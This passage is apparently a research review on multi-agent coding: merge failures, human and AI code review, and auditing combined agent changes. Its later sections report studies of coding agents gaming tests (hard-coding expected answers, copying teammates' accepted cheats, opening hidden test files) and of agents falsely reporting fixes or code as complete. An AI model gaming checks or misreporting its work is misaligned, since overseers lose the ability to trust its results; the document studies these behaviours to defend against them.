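| Outdated interface | The code doesn't build, or crashes when one part calls another | In 93 of Shen and Meng's 100 build conflicts, one branch used something the other had changed | Build and static checks on the merged code |
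| Different assumptions about a value | Clean merge, wrong result | Brun and colleagues found that 9% of clean merges failed to build or failed their tests | A test that uses both features |
| Interface that nobody owns, as in the rounding failure | Each part works, but the whole doesn't | Conway argued that parts fit badly if their designers don't talk | A test across the interface, with one agent or person responsible for it |
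| Overwritten work | An earlier feature stops working | In 5ESS, 3% of edits made within a day of a colleague's overlapped with it | Rerunning the earlier feature's tests |
| Duplicated work | Two versions of one feature | In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, another solution had replaced 15.6% of people's rejected pull requests | Comparing new tasks with those in progress |
| Broken promise | An agent reports code that isn't there | No close match in these studies | Comparing the report with the merged code |

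Overwriting matters most in hand-offs. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports that when agents worked in sequence, the second agent breaking the first one's feature was the main failure that a single agent would have avoided. The developers therefore had the first agent publish a check that constrained the second agent's work. This approach did better than every method they built for agents working at the same time.

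### Do the labels identify causes?

Khatua and colleagues suggest that models are trained to distrust claims they can't verify, which makes it hard for them to rely on a partner whose branch they can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the opposite problem. In more than 2,500 runs where agents represented different people or organisations, no agent went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both accounts could be right, but neither tested its explanation by changing how the models were trained.

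A behaviour can also be common in failed runs without causing the failures. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, incorrect verification appeared in 66% to 94% of failed runs, depending on the model, but also in 14% to 50% of successful ones. The difference suggests that verification matters, but to show that incorrect verification causes failures, researchers would have to improve verification and see whether more runs succeed.

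### Labels that depend on the setup

*Ask Your Advisor* points out that several of MAST's failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. A team without messages will therefore seem to have fewer problems of that kind. New ways of organizing a team also produce new failures. When CooperBench made one agent responsible for combining the code, 87% of the remaining failures came from that agent combining it incompletely or incorrectly. None of the original ten symptoms covers this, because the teams they described had no lead agent.

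Whether a behaviour counts as a failure can also depend on the setting. MAST classifies withholding information as a failure, but an agent negotiating for a buyer should keep the buyer's price limit private. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore defined 20 new failure modes that depend on whom each agent represents. In one of their software tasks, a security agent objected to a malicious package and the release agent shipped it anyway. MAST would label this "ignored another agent's input", but a better message might not have helped, because the security agent had no power to stop the release.

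Researchers don't always use MAST's labels consistently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a failure that didn't fit any MAST mode well and calls mode 2.4 the closest. It describes mode 2.4 as agents interpreting the same target differently, but MAST defines it as withholding information.

### Failures that leave no trace in the code

A taxonomy based on test results misses failures that don't affect those results. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks, although one had disclosed confidential information. Similarly, coding agents could write the same feature twice and discard one version. The final program would work, and only a record of the agents' actions would show the wasted effort.

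*Ask Your Advisor* counts runs without a recoverable trace as failures in its overall scores but leaves them out of its MAST percentages. If crashes are more likely than other failures to destroy the trace, those percentages will understate how common the causes of crashes are.

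## What human reviewers can check

In many projects, a person has to approve a pull request before it is merged. Reviewers can catch faults inside a single change, though less often than they hope to. They are much less likely to catch a failure that arises only when two changes are combined, because each change may be correct by itself. Agents can also produce changes faster than people can read them.

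### What reviewers find and miss

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied reviews at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 comments the researchers classified from real reviews, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most of the defects were small logical errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six comments concerned high-level problems.

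These figures don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, but the survey suggests why they rarely found deep ones. Programmers said they needed to understand a change more fully to find defects than for any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review. One explained that checking a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading much more code than the change contains. If two agents' changes cause a fault together, some of the code the reviewer needs to read may be in a branch they haven't opened.

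In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues analysed 9 million changes at Google. The median change had 24 lines, one person usually reviewed it, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Developers valued the process, but only two of the 44 who answered questions about a recent review said the comments had found a bug.

In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices on software quality*, McIntosh and colleagues found that reviewed code tended to have fewer defects in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. However, reviewing every change did not prevent all defects. In Qt 5.0, 222 of the 1,201 fully reviewed components (18%) had defects after release, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%), a difference that could be chance. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes approved without discussion had more defects.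 This is a correlation, but it suggests that an approval is worth less if the reviewer barely engaged with the change.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Human reviewers accept pull requests from agents less often than those from people. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* that projects accepted 83.8% of the agent-written requests in their sample and 91.0% of the human-written ones, after similar review times. Of the accepted agent requests, 54.9% were merged without any revision.

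*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a much wider gap in five projects, where 41% of agents' performance fixes were merged, compared with 80% of people's. Nearly all the agents' fixes came from Devin. About 95% of fixes approved by someone other than their author were merged, whether an agent or a person wrote them, so the study locates the gap at the approval step.

But the gap also depends on what happened to fixes that weren't approved. People's unapproved fixes were still merged 61% of the time, usually by their author, compared with only 12% of the agents'. If agents' unapproved fixes had been merged as often as people's, about 73% of all agent fixes would have reached the main code. The agents' unapproved fixes may have been worse, but some of the gap could be because people can merge their own work and Devin usually can't.

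It is harder to tell how many changes go in without a person reading them, because a person can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human participation in only 16%. But in projects that had requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect the projects more than whether an agent or a person wrote the request.

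The comments differed more than the participation rate did. In those shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with 2% of their comments on human-written requests. A project that counts comments as evidence of oversight would count these instructions too.

Other studies report quite different results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars had no human comment. This share probably depends heavily on which projects and comments researchers include. According to a summary of earlier work in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejected agent requests close without a comment on any specific line, so researchers often can't tell whether a reviewer suspected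 a clash with another change.

### Is review getting stricter or weaker?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' requests. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Requests also waited about 3.5 times as long. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

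The researchers think reviewers became used to approving agents' work as their workload grew. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give agents, or how to recognise a good change quickly. The typical request stayed the same size, but size is a poor measure of how hard a change is to review. Both studies can be right if people now review more of the agents' requests but examine each one less closely.

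### Two correct changes and one fault

A reviewer usually sees the lines that one branch changed. In STALE's price example, agent A's reviewer can see that the existing update function deletes the cached price, and agent B's reviewer sees a bulk update that writes new prices to the database. Each change is correct on its own branch, so a closer reading of either change wouldn't reveal the fault.

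One person who reviews both changes is more likely to catch the conflict, but only if they remember the cache when they reach the bulk update. Updating B's branch after A's change has merged puts both pieces of code in one place, but the review would still highlight only B's lines, and the reviewer would have to look for the cache elsewhere. This may be partly why such failures got past reviewers at Uber.

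Some coordination failures never reach a reviewer. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, points out that when an agent abandons a task because another agent finished it first, no pull request records the wasted work. In a simulation with 32 agents that chose tasks freely, 78% of completions repeated a task that was already finished. The agents were simple scripts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real coding agents duplicate work.

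### Twenty changes overnight

Suppose several agents open 20 pull requests overnight, and one person has to review them in the morning. At Google, the median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or roughly 39 minutes per change. At that rate, the 20 pull requests would take 13 hours to review, which is as much time as the median Google developer spent reviewing in five weeks.

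The time needed to review agents' changes depends on their size. A common guideline is to review no more than 200 lines an hour. Twenty changes of 24 lines each, the median size at Google, total 480 lines and would take at least 2.4 hours to review. If the agents' changes averaged 100 lines, reviewing twenty would take at least 10 hours.

Twenty changes also form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that might interact. If the reviewer spent only five minutes thinking about each pair, checking them all would take longer than reading the changes:

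| Task | Number | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each change | 20 | 39 minutes | 13 hours |
| Consider every pair | 190 | 5 minutes | 15.8 hours |
| Consider only pairs that share a file | About 14 | 5 minutes | 1.2 hours |

The last row assumes that pairs share files as rarely as simultaneous agent pull requests on GitHub do. Checking only the pairs that share files makes the work manageable, but reviewers would miss the outdated price if the cache and the bulk update were in different files. They would also miss faults that need three changes to occur. Because 20 changes form 1,140 groups of three, a person can't check them all by reading, and most have to be tested by running the combined code.

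### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every change without getting tired, and many projects already use them. In Duma and colleagues' data, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

The evidence on whether AI reviewers help is mixed. Duma and colleagues cite a study of more than 22,000 AI-written comments, which found that developers were more likely to change their code when a comment suggested specific code. Other studies they cite found that AI reviewers can save manual effort but may also produce more comments without shortening the wait for a decision. These results tell us more about how AI reviewers affect the review process than about whether their comments are correct, since a developer can follow a suggestion that fixes nothing.

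Practitioners also disagree about how accurate AI reviewers are. One article in Agarwal and colleagues' collection says CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs. Another says automated reviewers flag style problems but miss faults that appear only under load.

Even an accurate AI reviewer will miss the outdated price if it sees one pull request at a time, because, like a human reviewer in the same position, it can't see the other changes. Giving it all 20 changes would supply the missing information, but it would still have to work out which ones affect each other. Research from 2024, also cited by Duma and colleagues, found that automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than those requiring a broad understanding of the program. Newer models are probably better at this. A direct test would use pairs of changes that are correct alone but faulty together, and compare AI reviewers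 that see one change with AI reviewers that see both.

### When a reviewer edits the code

A reviewer who finds a fault may correct it while the agent is still working. The agent could keep the correction, misunderstand it or overwrite it. SWE-Touch, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, tests how agents respond to edits made while they work, although its main edits were deliberately wrong.

The researchers gave nine models 200 programming tasks. When an agent reached the relevant code, a program inserted an edit of about seven lines, along with a message from a simulated user who was sure the edit was right. The program tried up to three times, with increasingly insistent messages. The success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across the models. It fell by 1.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder.

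In one task, Django was saving a renamed record to the wrong database. The simulated user added a check that made the function stop early for every database except the default one. MiniMax M2.7 corrected the line that saved the record but kept the user's check, so the corrected line never ran for the other databases. It then reported that the fix was in place.

Models that revised or removed incorrect edits more often tended to lose less. But revising or removing edits could also destroy a valid correction, much as agents in ParallACT sometimes deleted code that another request needed.

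Tan and colleagues also tested small edits that were helpful but didn't complete the task. Average success across seven models barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.0%, so being interrupted did little harm by itself. They don't report whether the helpful edits survived, so we can't tell from this study how often agents would undo a valid correction.

How much it helps to explain an edit is also unclear. In a test with four models, adding a message that defended a wrong edit improved the results for one model and made them slightly worse for the other three. An accurate explanation might work better. Until there is better evidence, a reviewer who edits code during a task should check the final version, since the agent's report may not reveal that it dropped or misunderstood the correction.

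### Full review, review by risk, or review of requirements

A project that can't carefully review every change has to decide what people should read. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and Reddit threads in which programmers argue about this, and they present the arguments as hypotheses, which they didn't test.

The case for having a person review every change is that somebody then understands the whole program and can take responsibility for it. Many programmers also learn about their colleagues' work by reviewing it, and review can reveal problems in places nobody considered risky. The main objection is workload. Programmers report that they skim when they have too many changes to read, and approving a change after skimming it may create false confidence. To keep full review meaningful, a project would have to limit its agents' output to what people can read, which would give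 up much of the agents' speed.

In risk-based review, people read only the changes that could do serious damage, such as those to login or payment code, and automatic checks handle the rest. This lets reviewers concentrate on the most dangerous changes without delaying routine ones. But somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has read the change carefully, and two changes that each look safe, such as a price cache and a bulk update, can be harmful together. A project could treat a change as riskier when other open changes use the same code, but this would still miss connections that nobody has noticed.

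The third option is to review specifications and tests instead of code. For example, a reviewer could approve a requirement that the next lookup after any price change must return the new price, and a test for it. This takes much less time than comparing 190 pairs, and the requirement applies to the merged program no matter which agent wrote each part. The main objection is that people who stop reading the code gradually stop understanding it, a problem programmers call comprehension debt. They may then be unable to repair the program or see which requirements are missing. An agent's tests can also repeat the misunderstanding in its code.

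Reviewing requirements has the clearest advantage for catching failures between changes, because it is the only one of the three methods that starts from what the combined program should do. A reviewer with 20 changes could still read the code for the four riskiest in about 2.6 hours at the Google rate, then use the rest of the day to check the requirements and tests that cover all 20.

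## Tests and records for auditing agents' combined changes

A reviewer who approves requirements still has to check that the combined program meets them. An audit can do this in four steps: look for changes that might affect each other, test the changes alone and together, confirm that the agents couldn't have cheated on the tests, and consult a record of how the agents worked. Researchers have studied these steps separately, mostly with models, scripts or old code rather than human auditors.

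### Finding the changes that interact

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find interactions between pull requests. The researchers wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real projects, 32 or 33 per project, and made some depend on, duplicate or break others. An agent had to choose which requests to merge and in what order, and keep a list of the relations it found. The researchers established the correct relations by testing combinations of the changes, partly with tests hidden from the agents.

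The six models found between 35.2% and 57.7% of the critical relations, on a measure that gives a relation more weight if missing it would lead to a bad merge. In the simplest case, a conflict between two changes has full weight because an agent that misses it will merge both. A dependency between two changes that can both be merged has no weight because an agent that merges everything will include both anyway. The models also had to name the exact type of each relation, so their scores may understate how many relations they detected.

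When the researchers supplied the true relations, the models' scores for handling related changes rose by 22.3 to 50.2 percentage points, reaching 77.5% to 99.1%. Agents without this help respected at least 98.1% of the relations they had written down, so finding the relations seems harder than acting on them.

Only 27 of the 324 runs delivered a safe set of changes from the queue, and eight of those merged the largest set possible. Another 226 runs (69.8%) ended with an unsafe merge, and 59 merged nothing. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. Because the relations between pull requests were planted, the results can't be used to estimate how often real pull requests interact.

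An auditor could use a model's list to decide what to test first, but shouldn't skip a test because the list is empty. The auditor also shouldn't rely on looking for shared files, which would miss nearly half of the textual conflicts that Subramanian and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest a series of stricter checks (merging the text, building, testing, comparing with the specification) in which passing one never counts as passing the next.

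### Testing the changes alone and together

The second step is to run the same tests on the starting version, on each change alone and on the combination. A test that fails only on the combination suggests the kind of interference STALE measures. In an example from *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, a program makes two calls to tidy its spacing, and two developers each remove a different one. A spacing test passes on the starting version and on both branches but fails after the merge, because the merged program has neither call.

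With n changes, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more:

| Changes | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

If each test run takes ten minutes, testing every combination of 20 changes would take one machine about 20 years. Testing all 20 together takes only one run, so it makes more sense to start there. If they pass and the team merges all of them, the tests have run on the program that people will use.

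Testing pairs is useful when the team might merge only some of the changes. The full set can pass while a smaller set fails, because one change may happen to fix an incompatibility between two others. Testing all 190 pairs would take about 32 hours on one machine, or two hours on 16.

If the full set fails, the auditor can locate the cause by repeatedly halving it. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, describes a version that also finds changes that fail only in combination. It tests each half separately. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both pass, the failure needs something from each half, so the method searches one half while leaving the other applied, and then does the reverse. In Zeller's example, there are eight changes, and the program fails only if it contains both change 3 and change 6:

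| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Pass |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 to 8 | Fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fail, so change 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1 to 4 and 5, 6 | Fail |
| 7 | 1 to 4 and 5 | Pass, so change 6 is needed |

This takes seven tests, while testing every pair would take 28. The method can also find three changes that fail only together, which pairwise tests would miss. In five of BulkPR-Bench's 18 queues, at least one relation involved three changes.

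Zeller's basic method assumes that adding more changes never makes a failure disappear, that the failure has only one cause, and that every combination gives a clear result. Agents' changes can easily break the last assumption, because a change that depends on another won't run without it. Zeller's extended method tries smaller groups when a combination gives no clear result, but this takes more tests and may return more changes than necessary. If there are two separate faults, the search finds one, and the auditor has to repair it and search again. A test that fails at random can also send the search into the wrong half, so it helps to run important combinations twice, as Xiong and colleagues did.

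Companies already use halving on ordinary commits. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) examined 23 test failures in SAP's HANA database, in batches averaging 18.48 commits. SAP's system automatically halves a failing batch to find the faulty commit, which helps the company assign the repair. Batch testing can also save computing time. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites a study in which batches of two or four cut test runs by 44% to 50% in 85% of projects.

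None of this helps if no test covers the fault. Test-generation tools can fill some gaps. The one in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* missed most known conflicts but raised few false alarms. Another, in *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (2020), found 45 conflicting merges of two branches and 87 of more than two. An auditor can therefore take an alarm from such a tool seriously, but shouldn't assume that a merge is free of conflicts because the tool raised no alarm.

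### Can the tests be trusted?

An agent can pass a test without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such cheating spreads. Each programming problem had one wrong test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

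These results come from several of the 17 experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

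The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read its code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the code would stop cheating from spreading.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated before they had seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions left it out.

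Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid thinks agents treat the label as permission. The record also gave agents working code for a test they couldn't pass honestly, which probably explains why many copied rejected cheats too.

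The rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary projects, where honest code can usually pass the tests. They also depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. It is also unclear how far cheating carries over to new work. Among agents that continued to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. But in a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, no agent cheated on the second problem.

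Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can survive a process that picks the best of several solutions, and that agents running on small open-weight models can pass cheating to stronger models.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The experiments didn't test this advice, but BulkPR-Bench shows that visible tests can miss problems. Three simple programs merged whatever passed the benchmark's public tests, and none produced a safe result for a whole queue in any of the 18 projects. The researchers wrote the benchmark's hidden tests to detect relations they had planted, so an ordinary project's hidden tests would probably catch less.

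Hidden tests must be stored where agents can't open them, since agents in Destefanis and Aste's study opened test files in nearby folders. The auditor should also discard agents' edits to existing tests, as Xia and colleagues did. But hiding every test would make the agents' work worse, because agents in ParallACT did much better when they could run the tests. A reasonable compromise is to let agents see the tests for their own tasks and withhold some tests that cover several tasks.

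A reviewer should see the test output itself as well as the agent's account of it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), six models reviewed records of coding agents' work, and five of them caught more faulty changes and rejected fewer good ones when given the official test results. Some improvement was expected because the researchers had also used tests to decide which changes were correct.

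### A log of how the agents worked

Tests can show that the agents' combined changes fail, but not how the agents came to produce them. Sarkar's program grite keeps a log, stored with the Git repository, that can help explain this. It adds an entry whenever an agent claims a task, updates it or marks it finished. New entries go at the end, and nobody edits the old ones. Grite calculates each entry's identifier from its contents, so an altered entry no longer matches its identifier. Entries can also carry a cryptographic signature showing who wrote them.

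Agents can use the same records to coordinate. Sarkar compared three arrangements in the simulation with 32 scripted agents:

| Arrangement | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Claims only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Claims and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

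Claims alone did not prevent most of the duplication. They stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but another agent can claim the task after it is finished. The drop to 0% was almost guaranteed because the scripts always skipped finished tasks. Real agents might ignore the record, and Sarkar leaves a test with language models to future work.

The log records the duplicated work that pull requests leave out. It also shows when agents keep trying to claim tasks that others hold. In a separate simulation that involved only claims, Sarkar's detectors found 128 such cases.

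However, grite's "conflicting edits" are cases where one agent overwrites another's entry for a task, not conflicts in the code. An auditor couldn't tell from the log that a cache returns old prices, but once a test had exposed the fault, the log could show whether the two agents had been working at the same time.

A log must also be complete to be useful. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) audits nine features that researchers built with a coding agent in seven of their own projects. Three of the projects had no transcripts, and the reviewer reports covered only 111 of 132 known reviews.

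### Recording which agent wrote which lines

An auditor who finds a faulty line will want to know which session wrote it. Git can identify the commit that last changed the line, but that commit may contain work from several sessions.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for this information. For each range of lines, a record can show whether a person, a model or both wrote it, which model was used, and where to find the conversation. It can also include a fingerprint of the text so that tools can recognise lines that have moved. The format is at version 0.1.0 and still open for comment. It doesn't define where to store the records or how to update them when somebody merges branches or rebases one (replays its commits on top of newer code), which is a serious gap for an audit of combined changes.

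After each edit by a supported agent, Git AI, a tool that is now part of OpenAI, marks the new lines with the agent's session. When someone commits the code, the tool attaches this information as a note. According to its documentation, the notes survive merges and rebases, but renaming a file with `git mv` is a known gap.

Other proposals aim to prove that a record is authentic. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe a signed statement that links a commit to the logs of the sessions that affected it. They acknowledge that the signature shows who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is complete or true. They don't report using the system in practice. Morrison, in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, proposes signed lines in commit messages that name the people, bots and AI tools involved.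 The signature covers a fingerprint of the whole project's contents, which is meant to keep it valid after a rebase. But the fingerprint would presumably stop matching if the rebased branch picked up other people's changes.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes TRACE as a hardware-backed record of the software, tools and policies involved in an agent's run. It could help show that an agent ran under the approved rules, but unlike the similarly named Agent Trace, it doesn't record who wrote each line of code.

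If nobody recorded which product wrote a pull request, *AgenTag* (2026) can often identify the product, mainly from the wording of the description and commit messages. This wouldn't help an auditor distinguish between sessions of the same product.

### What people have tried

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with human reviewers. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners to review human-written code in which some passages were falsely labelled as model-written and shown with a supposed prompt. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements didn't suggest a more thorough reading. Fourteen of them used the prompt to guide their review. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found.

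Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues built a tool that shows the planning conversation behind each line of code (*Tracybot*, 2026). Of 24 people surveyed, 21 rated it favourably as a clear way to show the developer's intent. They had only seen screenshots, so their ratings don't show that the tool helps people find faults.

| Audit step | Evidence | Use by people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing interactions | Six models on 18 queues | No trial with human auditors |
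| Testing combinations and halving | Replayed merges and company test systems | Developers use it for ordinary commits |
| Withholding tests from agents | Benchmarks and Vaid's recommendation | No trial with human auditors |
| Reading a process log | Scripted agents | No trial with human auditors |
| Tracing lines to sessions | Draft standards and early tools | Small studies that didn't measure faults found |

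### An audit of five changes

Suppose five agents change an online shop's price service overnight, and each agent's work passes the tests it can see:

- **A** saves a copy of each price after reading it, and deletes the copy when somebody updates that price.
- **B** rewrites the nightly import so that it sends all the new prices to the database at once.
- **C** adds a discount for members.
- **D** adds a page showing past prices.
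- **E** repairs the conversion of prices to euros.

The auditor first adds a withheld test that looks up a price, runs the import, and checks that the next lookup returns the new price. Without this test, the auditor could miss the most serious fault.

Next, the auditor records the starting version and the five branches, discards the agents' edits to existing tests, and runs trial merges of all ten pairs. None of the pairs has a textual conflict. The auditor then runs the full test suite on the starting version, on each change alone, and on all five changes together, for a total of seven runs.

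Change E fails a withheld test when tested alone. Its code hard-codes the expected answer for the amount in the visible test but converts other amounts wrongly. The auditor sends the change back, removes its code from the agents' shared files and checks whether any other agent had read it.

The import test passes on the starting version and on each change alone, but fails on all five together. The auditor removes E and searches the other four:

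| Run | Changes applied | Import test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C, D | Fail |
| 9 | A, C | Pass |
| 10 | B, D | Pass |
| 11 | A with B, D | Fail, so A is needed |
| 12 | B with A, C | Fail, so B is needed |
| 13 | A, B | Fail, which confirms the cause |

If the project has line records, the auditor can use them to find the two sessions. The auditor can see in the log that the sessions overlapped and that B's branch started from code that had no cache. An agent then updates B to build on A, so that the import also deletes the saved copies. The four changes pass in a fourteenth test run. If the team leaves out C or D, the auditor should test the smaller set before merging it.

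At ten minutes per run, the audit's tests take two hours and 20 minutes. Testing the starting version, each of the five changes alone and all 26 combinations would take 32 runs, or five hours and 20 minutes on one machine. A team with several machines could reasonably do that for five changes and skip the search, but with 20 changes it would have to use halving.
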